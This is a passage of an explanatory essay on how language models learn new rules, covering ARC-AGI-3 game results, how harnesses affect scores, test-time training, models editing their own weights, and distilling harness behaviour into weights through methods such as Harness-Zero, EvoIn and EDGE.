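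That comparison makes the models look worse than they are. The prompt said that a fixed program had produced the outputs, but it didn't describe the imaginary computer or the greater weight it gave to short programs. A model that assigned different but reasonable probabilities would also score badly, as Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge. When models had to continue a string, 89% of the mismatch concerned where the string would end, and the researchers' selection of tasks had made the standard unreliable on that point. Even when only the choice between 0 and 1 was counted, 69 of 80 set-ups did worse than the equal-chances predictor.

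As the models saw more examples, they went from a wrong answer to a right one 13,702 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 6,545 times. The exact method went from wrong to right 406 times and from right to wrong only 46 times, and it always returned to the right answer. A learner with different expectations could also abandon a right answer, but only while a wrong rule it preferred still fitted the examples.

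Of the wrong answers, 41% were exact copies of an output from the examples, and this share rose to 70% by the eighth example. Copying a nearby example is a crude form of lookup. The models' accuracy improved, so they were learning something from the context, but they didn't keep to a rule as consistently as an algorithm for eliminating hypotheses would.

### Games without instructions

In these studies, the researchers chose the examples, but in ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the ARC test, the model has to find its own by acting. The test consists of 135 small games made for it. Of these, 25 are public and the rest are private, with rules that have little in common with those of the public games. Each game is played on a 64 × 64 grid of cells in 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told what these actions do or how to win.

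The score depends on how many actions the player needs, which brings it close to Chollet's idea of measuring how efficiently a system learns. As the ARC Prize Foundation defines it, the score for a level is:

(human actions / model's actions)²

The human figure is typical of first-time players, and the reward for beating it is capped. A model that needs 20 actions where people need 10 gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a model that plays the first two as efficiently as people do and fails the rest gets 3/15, or 20%. A low score can therefore mean either that a model couldn't finish the games or that it took many more actions than people to finish them.

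When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined what two later models were doing wrong: GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. ARC Prize used coding agents to compare 160 recorded games with written solutions, and people checked the findings.

The models often mistook a new game for one they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as the bat-and-ball game Breakout. The models then used up actions testing the rules of the wrong game. This closely fits the definition of lookup-style generalisation, in which a model takes its answer from a superficially similar case.

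Other failures came from not combining observations. In cd82, Opus had discovered by its sixth action that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never planned to rotate the container to the right position and then pour.

A model could solve a level without understanding how it worked. In the game ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept acting on the same theory until the end.

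Some of GPT-5.5's difficulties may be due to the test harness, which didn't preserve its private reasoning from one action to the next. To see how GPT-5.5 was interpreting the games, ARC Prize also had to use a special mode that made it explain itself, so recordings made in that mode may not be typical.

### Symbolic notes and home-made tools

By September, the best models were playing very differently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra reduced unfamiliar games to a compact notation of its own. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to the mechanisms with colours 8 and 10. Another note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meant that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

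With notes like these, the model doesn't have to work out the state and the plan again from a picture of 4,096 cells. The notes also separate the rules of the game from the current position, so the model can apply the same rule to a new layout. Claude Opus 5 had shown similar behaviour in July, when it translated games into algebra, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Nobody has published a test that removes or alters particular notes, so it isn't known how much of the improvement depends on them.

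ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox where the model could write and run code. Like a recursive language model, Astra could use programs to handle information that would otherwise fill its context. It wrote a separate set of tools for each game. For tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' movements, and another to check its predictions against what happened on the board.

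These programs are algorithms in the ordinary sense, regardless of what circuits produced them. The route-finding program is weak evidence of learning during the game, because maze search is a textbook exercise. The rules for combat and patrols are better evidence, because Astra had to find out how both worked in this game.

### The same weights in two harnesses

The scores that made headlines came from two simpler harnesses, neither of which let Astra run code. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It carries forward the notes a model writes in its visible replies, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to keep the private reasoning between actions and to replace a long history with a summary (compaction).

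These are Astra's scores on the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

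In the first row, the Provider Adapter raised the score by more than 60 points even with reasoning turned off, when there should be little or no private reasoning to retain. This suggests that retained reasoning doesn't fully explain the gain. The handling of the longer history probably matters a great deal, but ARC Prize didn't report the effect of each feature separately.

Another odd result is that Astra did worse with low effort than with none in the Standard harness. One possible reason is that without private reasoning, the model puts more of its thinking into the visible reply, which the harness preserves. At low effort, some of that thinking may move into private reasoning and get lost. Comparing the length and content of the notes at the two settings would be an easy way to test this.

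OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games in a July test with the official harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and removed the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves and brief notes about them, but it had to work out much of the game again before each new action.

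OpenAI ran this test itself on public games, which the foundation refuses to use for official scores because developers may have prepared for them. The later result with Astra is more convincing because the foundation ran both harnesses on games it had kept private. Chollet accepted that general settings available to every customer are fair, in remarks quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He still objected to harnesses built for the benchmark.

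### What the gap says about memory

Both harnesses used the same weights, so the gap can't come from a difference in what the weights store about the games. The weights supply general abilities such as exploring, forming hypotheses and planning. The rules and current state of a particular game have to stay in the context, and the Standard harness discards more of that information.

OpenAI adds that it trains and deploys its models with access to their earlier reasoning and to summaries of long conversations. The Standard harness therefore removes something the models learned to rely on, so its scores are a poor estimate of how well they work in OpenAI's products. It does measure whether a model can decide what to write down. ARC Prize argues that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

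The Provider Adapter retains private reasoning between moves, which makes it closer in one respect to the human tests, where people remembered their earlier thoughts. Outsiders can't read that reasoning, so they can check whether Astra's visible notes contain a correct rule, but not whether the private reasoning does.

Models should be compared in the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement on 7.8% within a few months, and the Provider Adapter can't account for it.

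Harnesses help other companies' models too. Claude Opus 5 officially scored 30.2%, but it cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia. However, a harness may contain its designers' knowledge of particular games. An early harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but left it at 0% on another. Its designers had seen three of the public games while building it.

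### Undisclosed practice

Astra's efficiency may come from inferring new rules quickly, from having trained on many similar games, or from both. Training on similar games would be a case of amortisation, in which part of the inference is done during training, leaving less to do during the task.

OpenAI's July post covers how its models learn to use their memory, but neither it nor ARC Prize's account of Astra establishes whether the models practised on games like these. As with the earlier ARC puzzles, a developer could generate many similar games for training, even though the test games are private. The ARC Prize Foundation considers that a form of overfitting, but it cannot inspect a company's training data.

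Claude Opus 5 was also developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and there is some indirect evidence that it was trained on similar games. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder reports that it improved on Opus 4.8 by much less there than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, although the test can't identify what Anthropic used, and Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement.

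A model that states a game's rules before its first move must have recognised them rather than learned them by playing. That may be a sensible use of experience, but it isn't adaptation during the task. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show that Astra can deal with games it hasn't seen, but without information about its training, we can't tell from them how new the games' mechanics were to it.

### Training on a single puzzle

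Test-time training stores what a model learns about a task in its weights instead of its context, at least during the task. Akyürek and colleagues applied this to ARC puzzles in 2024. According to Akyürek's later thesis, the method worked significantly better on abstract reasoning tasks than giving the model the same kind of examples in its context.

Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, describe how a more recent system, VARC, does it:

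1. Before the test, a network trains on other ARC puzzles.
2. A new puzzle comes with two to four pairs of grids that show the rule. The system makes extra pairs by rotating, flipping and recolouring them.
3. The network trains on these pairs, adjusting its weights to predict each output grid from its input grid.
4. The updated network then predicts the output for the test grid.

Rotating and reflecting each example pair gives eight versions of it, so three pairs become 24 before any recolouring. The training signal comes only from the outputs that the puzzle provides, and the system is never given the answer to the test. A network could still memorise all 24 versions without finding the rule, so only its answer on the test grid shows which it has done.

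Test-time training produced a large jump in scores on ARC. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that no system had scored much above 20% on the first version before 2024, when the ARChitects team used it to reach 53.5%. In 2025, Nvidia's team won the contest on the harder second version with 24%, by combining test-time training with generated puzzles in a 4-billion-parameter model.

Scores have since risen much further. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports winning scores of 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 in December and 72.56% in the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest. These figures come from a small news site. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation only in general terms, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from changing the models' weights.

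### Learning a game while playing it

Unlike a puzzle, a game supplies its examples one at a time. Onoda and colleagues built a small network, WARC, to learn from each example as it arrives. It has 35 million parameters and works on images of the board, so it isn't a language model. It first trains on recordings of people playing other ARC-AGI-3 games. In a new game, it predicts the next image of the board and uses the difference between its prediction and the actual image to update all its weights.

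After every action, WARC makes 20 small updates to its weights, using recent moves, older moves and rotated copies of both. Training again on older moves helps it keep what it has learned. At the end of each recording, the researchers discard the updated weights and start again from the pretrained ones.

They tested it on 69 mechanics, such as a tile that rotates whatever lands on it. The table shows how accurately each method predicted the cells that a mechanic changed, and how many mechanics it learned reliably, which means that accuracy reached 80% and stayed there:

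| Method | Average accuracy | Mechanics learned reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network, no updates | 18.4% | 14% |
| Lookup of similar earlier moves | 32.9% | 23% |
| Updates, no pretraining | 35.0% | 49% |
| WARC (pretraining and updates) | 69.1% | 81% |

The lookup method searched for an earlier move where the same action had affected a cell with the same surroundings, then copied the result. Its low score suggests that copying local patterns isn't enough for most mechanics, although a lookup with a better measure of similarity might score higher.

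Onoda and colleagues also tested whether WARC had memorised particular moves. After it had seen a mechanic 10 to 19 times in one recording, they stopped the updates and tested it on other recordings of the same game. On moves it hadn't seen, accuracy rose to about 80% for key presses and 70% for clicks. On the second level, which it hadn't reached during training, click accuracy was only about 40%. WARC had therefore learned something more general than a list of moves, but not always a rule that covered the whole game.

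WARC also overextended what it learned. Its new rule for how an object moves was a heuristic that worked only when nothing was in the way. The first time a wall blocked the object, WARC predicted that the object would pass straight through. In those cases, it left unchanged only 58% of the cells that should have stayed the same, compared with 89% for the network without updates.

When WARC guided a simple exploration program on the public games, it raised the official score from 0.15% to 0.46%, with a limit of 1,000 actions. Even perfect predictions raised it only to 1.39%, because the program had no good way to work out the goal. WARC's score is far below what frontier models now achieve with fixed weights. But WARC is also far smaller, so comparing them isn't a fair test of learning in the weights against learning in the context.

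Language models can also train while they play. *AgentOdyssey* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B this way in a text adventure, using an easier version of the game because the original was too hard for the model. Of the methods compared, training the model on its own experience and giving it a short-term memory led to the most progress. But the trained model got worse at answering diagnostic questions even though its progress in the quest didn't suffer, so the game score alone would not have shown the decline.

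### Training text written by the model

In SEAL, a method from 2025, a model writes its own training examples from a document. It needs them because ordinary documents, unlike ARC puzzles and games, don't come with outputs to learn from.

*Agentic-TTT* (2026) reproduces SEAL's procedure for teaching a model the contents of an article. The model writes a list of the article's implications, called a self-edit. The system cuts the list into segments, puts the article's title at the start of each, and adds the original text. Training on this material then changes the model's weights. In other tasks, a self-edit can also include training settings, such as the size of the updates.

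SEAL also trains the model to write better self-edits. The system applies several self-edits, measures the results, and builds a new training set from them (*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, 2026). SEAL discards the weights trained on a particular article at the end of each episode, as *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) notes, while the improved ability to write self-edits carries over to the next round. The model therefore gets better at studying over time, but it has to study each article again.

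A model trained on the implications of an article could be storing more facts in a form that is easier to retrieve, without learning a procedure.

Some of SEAL's successors change the model's weights without gradient descent. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, the model writes a program that directly constructs an edit to its weights. The system accepts the edit only if it improves results on problems hidden from the model that wrote it. The edited model then writes the next edit, so these changes can accumulate, unlike SEAL's temporary ones.

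*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that an open model with 27 billion parameters used this method to improve its accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 unseen problems. The researchers had fixed the test in advance, which makes a lucky choice of comparison less likely. They also measured how often answers hit the 16,384-token limit. An edit could raise the score just by helping the model finish within that limit, without teaching it a new way to solve the problems.

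### Changes to deployed models

None of these experiments updated the weights of a deployed frontier model during a user's task. OpenAI's account of how its products handle long tasks describes retained reasoning and summaries, which are both part of the context. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* still treats freezing a model before deployment as the normal practice in November 2026. No developer cited here reports changing weights during a task, though a company could do so without announcing it.

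Changing a model's weights during a task carries practical risks. A provider that kept separate weights for each user would have to store and test every set, and one that merged everyone's changes could spread a mistake or a private detail to other users. The fall in *AgentOdyssey*'s question-answering scores also shows that an update can help with the current task while harming an ability nobody was checking. A bad note in the context is easier to fix, because the user can delete it or start a new conversation.

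## Moving a harness's behaviour into the weights

A developer can also change a model's weights after a task is over, by training on records of successful work so that the next version of the model starts with the behaviour. If a specialised harness guided that work, the training may carry over part of what the harness contributed. Harness distillation tries to do this on purpose, and then removes the harness.

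The harness can make a large difference even when the weights stay the same. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) reports that a model's success at coding tasks changed when its harness shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work. Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks for *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. For the same model, pass rates differed by no more than 8 points between harnesses, but tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A behaviour in the weights needs no instructions in the context, so it can take far fewer tokens.

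Knowledge can pass from one agent to another without any training. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, by Luo, Wang and colleagues, sorts methods by whether the knowledge ends up in a model's weights, in reusable files such as notes and scripts, or in the harness.

### Context distillation

Suppose a model does better at a task when its prompt includes a page of advice. Context distillation trains the model to respond without the page as it would have responded with it. The same model is both the teacher, which gets the task and the advice, and the student, which gets only the task.

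Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, use a typical loss for this. Leaving out a condition described later, it is:

L = Σₜ Σᵧ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

Here t runs over the positions in an answer and y over all the tokens that could come next. The model gives token y the probability p(y) without the advice and q(y) with it. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Training treats q as fixed and changes the weights to bring p closer to it.

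For example, a model that has just edited a spreadsheet can either check its work or finish. Without advice, it gives checking a probability of 20% and finishing 80%. With advice, the figures are 90% and 10%. The loss at this point is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1), or 1.36. Once training has raised the probability of checking without advice to 80%, the loss is 0.04.

Xie and colleagues calculate both sets of probabilities on text that the student wrote. The student therefore gets corrections in the situations it reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes. A student that only copied the teacher's text would encounter few of these situations in training.

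As with other kinds of distillation, the student can learn different things while matching the same outputs. It could learn to check every spreadsheet or only those that resemble the ones in training.

This method works when the help is text. A specialised harness also has tools, and code that blocks certain actions. If the teacher calls a tool that the student won't have later, copying the call is useless.

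### Harness-Zero step by step

In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) deal with this problem by translating the harness's guidance into actions the student can take. They tested the method on editing spreadsheets, operating simulated apps in the AppWorld benchmark, and retrosynthesis, which means predicting which molecules could react to produce a given one.

The student was Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. It worked in a minimal harness whose only tool runs a command in a Linux shell. For each kind of work, the procedure had five stages:

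1. Evolve a specialised harness. Another model, Kimi K3, read the records of the student's failed attempts and wrote tools, instructions, notes and automatic checks to prevent similar failures. It then tested the student with the new harness and repeated the process on the remaining failures, for three rounds in all. The rules forbade anything specific to one task, such as a particular cell address.
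2. Turn the harness into a guide for a reviewer. A tool becomes a description of how to get the same result with shell commands, and a check that blocked an action becomes a warning to the reviewer.
3. Collect corrected attempts. The student works in the minimal harness and proposes one action at a time. The reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the guide and either accepts the action or writes a replacement. The minimal harness runs the result, and the student continues from there.
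4. Fine-tune the student on the accepted actions.
5. Remove the specialised harness, the guide and the reviewer. The student keeps only the minimal harness.

One automatic check for spreadsheets protects cells that already have contents. If the student proposes a command that would overwrite such cells, the reviewer gets a warning and can replace the command with one that first finds out which cells are empty. The student sees the replacement's output and continues as if it had proposed that command itself.

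The reviewer has to write each replacement in the student's voice and base it on what the student has seen. It can't open the student's files or look up the answer. To get more information, it has to make the student run a command, so that the information also appears in the training example. Ye and colleagues capped replacements at one to five per attempt, depending on the task and the round of collection.

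The loss for the fourth stage is:

L = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | cₜ)

where aₜ is the action accepted at step t and cₜ is everything the student could see at that point. Training makes each accepted action more likely in that situation. Unlike context distillation, this copies the chosen text and not a full set of probabilities, and a stronger model wrote part of the text.

### The retained share

Before training, the student averaged 23.3% across the three kinds of work. Attaching the specialised harnesses raised the average to 41.7%. After distillation the student scored 44.3% without them.

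A useful way to read these figures is to divide the gain after distillation by the gain from the harness:

retained share = (distilled − original) / (original with harness − original)

| | Original model | With specialised harness | Distilled, harness removed | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 31.0% | 39.0% | 44.0% | 13/8, or 163% |
| AppWorld | 26.8% | 48.2% | 58.9% | 32.1/21.4, or 150% |
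| Retrosynthesis | 12.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% | 18/26, or 69% |
| Average | 23.3% | 41.7% | 44.3% | 21.0/18.4, or 114% |

A model can't retain more than the harness gave it, so a share above 100% means some of the gain came from elsewhere. One possible source is the reviewer, a much stronger model than the student. Another is the fine-tuning itself, since training on successful attempts often helps whether or not a harness guided them.

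Ye and colleagues measured the effect of fine-tuning alone by training the student on its own successes in the minimal harness. This raised the AppWorld score to 50.0%, slightly higher than the specialised harness did, so at least 23 of the 32 points gained there did not require distilling a harness. However, this control had twice as many attempts and produced 497 successful examples, compared with 282 for Harness-Zero. It left the spreadsheet score at 31.0% and raised retrosynthesis only to 14.0%, so the guidance seems to have mattered much more for those two tasks.

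The retrosynthesis harness supplied programs for generating and checking candidates, along with knowledge about chemical reactions, whereas the other two mainly enforced routines such as inspecting a file before changing it. Ye and colleagues suggest that routines are easier than chemistry to learn from a few hundred examples, which would explain the lower share for retrosynthesis.

These results come from three separate students. When the team trained a single student on all three sets of examples, it averaged 35.8%, recovering 68% of the harness gain. It scored 47% on spreadsheets, slightly better than the specialist, but did much worse than the specialists on AppWorld (39.3%) and retrosynthesis (21%).

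Distillation also cut the average input for a retrosynthesis task from 118,100 tokens with the specialised harness to 15,400. Part of this reduction comes from dropping the harness's instructions, which the model otherwise has to process for every task.

### How much could be chance

The tests were small, covering 100 spreadsheet tasks, 56 AppWorld scenarios of three tasks each, and 100 retrosynthesis tasks. Most of the figures come from a single run.

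On average, the distilled students score 2.6 points higher than the original model with its harness. If the runs are treated as independent samples, the 95% margin of error on that lead is about 9 points either way. On AppWorld, the lead is 33 scenarios to 27. Both systems faced the same tasks, so comparing their results task by task might narrow the margin, but this can't be done from the published averages. It is therefore too early to say that the students surpassed the harness.

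The team trained the spreadsheet student twice more with different random seeds, and it scored 43% and 49%. All three runs beat the 39% scored with the harness attached, so the first result is less likely to be due to a lucky training run. But all the runs used the same 100 tasks, and the 39% comes from a single run.

The gains over the original model are better supported. The gain is 18 points in retrosynthesis, with a margin of error of about 11, and 21 points on average, with a margin of error of about 8. The 13-point gain on spreadsheets alone is borderline.

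The retained share is less certain than either gain because it is one noisy number divided by another. For retrosynthesis, sampling error alone makes anything from about 30% to 130% plausible, so the 69% figure is too imprecise to show how much chemistry a 9-billion-parameter model can absorb.

### Right answers and useful corrections

In the study's most informative experiment, Ye and colleagues compared six ways of collecting training examples. They collected 500 retrosynthesis attempts each way, trained a fresh copy of the student on each set, and tested all six copies in the minimal harness. They kept both failed and successful attempts, so every copy trained on the same number of examples. The original student scored 12%.

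| Source of the training attempts | Attempts that succeeded | Score of the trained student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol working alone | 52.0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the specialised harness | 62.0% | 3% |
| Student with the specialised harness | 39.4% | 12% |
| Student, corrected by a reviewer with no guide | 44.2% | 11% |
| Student, corrected by a reviewer who knew the answer | 98.6% | 15% |
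| Student, corrected by a reviewer with the procedural guide | 59.4% | 30% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to whether the student learned a procedure or stored answers. The student trained on attempts from the reviewer with the guide did twice as well on new molecules as the student trained on attempts from the reviewer who knew the answers, even though its training set had fewer correct attempts (297 compared with about 493). A student that stored answers, or blended the answers for similar molecules, should have gained more from the set with more correct answers. The difference is 15 points with a margin of about 11, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

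The result makes sense if the student was learning a method. A reviewer who knows the answer can steer an attempt towards the right molecules for reasons missing from the student's context. A student trained on that attempt can memorise the choice but can't repeat the reasoning on another molecule. Following the guide, the reviewer started from a general reaction pattern, proposed several candidates and checked each one with chemistry software. The student can follow those steps for a new molecule, and it can learn them even from an attempt that ends in the wrong answer.

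The numbers can be read in other ways, because the reviewers in the last two rows differed both in whether they knew the answers and in whether they had a guide. The experiment didn't include a reviewer with both. If a student with such a reviewer had also scored about 30%, we would conclude that the guide helps and that knowing the answers does no harm. A score near 15% would suggest that access to the answers makes the corrections worse.

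The guide also wasn't purely procedural, because it came from a harness that included general knowledge about reactions, and the student may have picked up some of that knowledge. In the retrosynthesis set, the reviewer replaced 88% of the student's actions and wrote 94% of the text that the student trained on. The comparison with the unguided reviewer suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol's writing alone wasn't enough, but it isn't known whether that reviewer intervened as often.

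Even if the student did learn a procedure, a score of 30% is far below what a correct algorithm would achieve. Chemistry software still does the exact checking. The weights seem to encode a method for organising the work and a tendency to call that software, much as a person can learn when to use a calculator without learning to do its calculations.

Results from one model and one domain can't establish how general this is. The team repeated some of the comparisons on spreadsheets and AppWorld, where the guided reviewer also produced the best students, but only the retrosynthesis experiments included the reviewer that had the answers.

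The other rows of the table show how demonstrations can fail. The student that copied GPT-5.6 Sol's work in the specialised harness kept calling tools it no longer had, and many of its attempts ran out of turns. Copying GPT-5.6 Sol's work in the minimal harness avoided that problem but didn't help. On spreadsheets it lowered the student's score from 31% to 20%, and in 13% of tasks the student repeated the same command at least five times. The student trained with guided corrections never did this. A strong model rarely makes the student's mistakes, so its demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from them.

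### Habits that carried over

Ye and colleagues also found 28 patterns of behaviour in the records that the original model showed with the specialised harness but not without it, each on at least ten test tasks. On average, the distilled students showed each pattern on 82.3% of the relevant tasks.

Some habits transferred more reliably than others. The student converted its molecules to a standard notation in all 73 relevant retrosynthesis tasks, and it protected filled spreadsheet cells in 24 of 26 tasks. On AppWorld, it fetched every page of a long list in only 21 of 53 tasks, although this takes only a simple loop and missing a page can ruin an answer.

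The average probably overstates the transfer a little. The team chose tasks on which the original model had failed to show a pattern in one run, so the original model scores zero by construction. On a second run, it would probably have shown some of the patterns by chance. Selection alone can't explain the whole gap between 0% and 82%, but the true effect is probably somewhat smaller.

### Removing references to the harness

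In *EvoIn*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the student use the specialised harness while it produces training examples, then edit the examples. Their tasks mostly involve long documents. The original harness lets a model search a document, read selected lines, run code and keep notes.

Claude Opus 4.7 analysed failures and proposed changes to the harness over ten rounds for each of 23 kinds of task. One question was how many games each player on a baseball team played at second base in 1872. With the original harness, the model listed two of the nine players and got one wrong. With the revised harness, it wrote down each value with its source line, sorted the rows with code, rechecked a doubtful one and got all nine right.

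The student, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, then solved training tasks with the best harness for each kind of task. A second model rewrote the successful attempts so that they made sense in the original harness. For example, it deleted a reference to a mandatory "Step 0" but kept the search that the step had prompted. A program replayed each edited attempt in the original harness to make sure that it still worked. Finally, the team trained the student on about 12,000 of these attempts and tested it in the original harness:

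| | Familiar kinds of task | Six other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.0% | 19.0% |
| Trained on successes from the original harness | 37.8% | 18.4% |
| Trained on successes from the evolved harnesses, not rewritten | 45.0% | 19.7% |
| Full method | 46.8% | 28.2% |

Training on ordinary successes added little, so most of the gain depended on the evolved harnesses. Rewriting made little difference on familiar tasks but accounted for nearly all of the gain on the other benchmarks. Without rewriting, the student cited nonexistent instructions to justify its actions, called tools that weren't available, and ran out of turns on 19.4% of the unfamiliar examples, compared with 6.1% for the full method. It had learned the harness's vocabulary along with the procedure, and could use the procedure reliably only on tasks where that vocabulary didn't cause problems.

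The score on familiar tasks may be a little too high, because the team chose the best harness for each kind of task by its results on the same 100 examples later used as the test. The student never trained on those examples, but the choice of harness could favour them. The six other benchmarks don't have this problem, and their gain of 9.2 points across 2,064 examples is well beyond sampling error.

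Much of the gain came from using stronger models to propose the harness changes and rewrite the attempts. When Qwen did both itself, it still gained 6 points on familiar tasks but nothing on the others. Having about half as many training examples doesn't explain the lack of gain on the other tasks, because a student trained on only 1,752 examples from the main pipeline reached 22.0% on those benchmarks. The gain was also smaller when the student was Gemma-4-31B, which improved by 3.4 points on familiar tasks and 1.0 on the others, the latter within sampling error.

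Dou and colleagues' main results don't include the original model with the evolved harness attached, so they give no retained share.

### When advice stops helping

EDGE combines context distillation with reinforcement learning. It keeps written advice drawn from the model's earlier attempts. For each training task, the model makes eight attempts, four with a piece of advice in the prompt and four without. If, for example, three attempts succeed with the advice and only one succeeds without it, the advice has raised the success rate by 50 percentage points, and the model trains to match its own advised behaviour. If the advice doesn't help, EDGE turns off the distillation loss for that task.

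This condition was essential. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 82.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 90.4% with EDGE. With EDGE but no distillation loss, it reached 83.6%. When the model had to learn from all the advice, helpful or not, it scored 72.3%. In a run with a fixed collection of advice, the advice helped at first but did harm after about 100 training steps, probably because it no longer suited the improved model.

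Xie and colleagues report that the model keeps 96.0% of its performance when the advice is taken away. This figure includes what the model could already do without the advice, so it doesn't measure how much of the improvement was kept. Suppose a model scores 80% before it gets any advice and 90% with it. If it scores 86.4% without advice after training, it keeps 96% of its performance but 64% of the gain. A model that learned nothing from the advice would still score 80%, which is 89% of its performance with advice.

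### A picture generator and its harness

*Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture over several steps. The harness uses a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to expand the user's request into a detailed prompt, check the picture and try again, up to five times.

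During training, the teacher reads both the request and the harness's best prompt, while the student reads only the request. At each of K steps in the student's own drawing process, both predict how the picture should change. The loss is the average squared difference between the two predictions:

L = (1/K) Σₖ ‖uₖ − vₖ‖²

where uₖ is the student's prediction and vₖ the teacher's. It does the same job as the loss for text, but with directions of change in place of token probabilities.

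The generator's average score without the harness rose from 60.5 to 65.1 across four benchmarks. The original generator scored 81.8 with the full harness, so the new weights kept 21% of the harness's gain (4.57 of 21.31 points). This share ranged from 38% on a benchmark about combining objects correctly to 15% on one that requires reasoning about the request.

A low share is unsurprising, because much of the harness's benefit comes from checking pictures, trying again and submitting the best one, which a generator that draws a single picture can't do. The harness's language model can also supply facts and inferences that the picture generator may lack, and training could pass on only what the prompts contained. Matching the prompts to the requests did matter, since the student scored just 61.1 when its teacher was given prompts written for other requests.

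Wang and colleagues also put the trained generator back in a harness, but one without any learned skills. This combination averaged 82.3, slightly above the 81.8 of the original generator in a harness that had learned skills from experience. They take this as a sign that the skills had moved into the weights. But the new combination was ahead on only one benchmark and slightly behind on the other three.

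Together with the retrosynthesis result, this suggests that a model can more easily absorb steps it can carry out itself than knowledge or checks supplied from outside. But the studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison of their retained shares to test this properly.

### Does the behaviour survive in a new harness?

Removing a harness is easier than moving to an unfamiliar one. Harness-Zero trains and tests its students in the same minimal harness. EvoIn's rewritten examples all come from the harness later used to test the student, so its results on other benchmarks show transfer to new tasks but not to new harnesses. The recursive language models described earlier also kept the same harness when they moved from short inputs to long ones.

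Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the harder case in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*. They trained models with reinforcement learning on attempts from several coding harnesses, then tested them in those harnesses and in one left out of training. Ye and colleagues describe the omitted harness as a minimal one in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting.

Reinforcement learning gave modest gains over supervised fine-tuning in the harnesses used for training, but no significant gain in the new harness. This was true whether the training compared attempts only within each harness or pooled them across harnesses. The choice of harness at test time made a much larger difference than the choice of training method.

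This is evidence that practice in several harnesses isn't enough to produce a portable skill, though it doesn't show that portable skills are impossible. The team left out only one harness and didn't collect new attempts as the models improved, and a gain that isn't significant could still be real but small. The models also had no rewritten examples, and without rewriting, EvoIn's student lost most of its advantage on unfamiliar tasks. Nobody has tested whether corrections like Harness-Zero's or rewriting like EvoIn's would carry a procedure into a harness the student has never used.

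### What developers disclose

At least one developer, the Chinese company Xiaomi, deliberately varies the harness as well as the tasks when it trains its models. Its report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) explains that training in a single harness can tie a model's strategies to the details of that harness.

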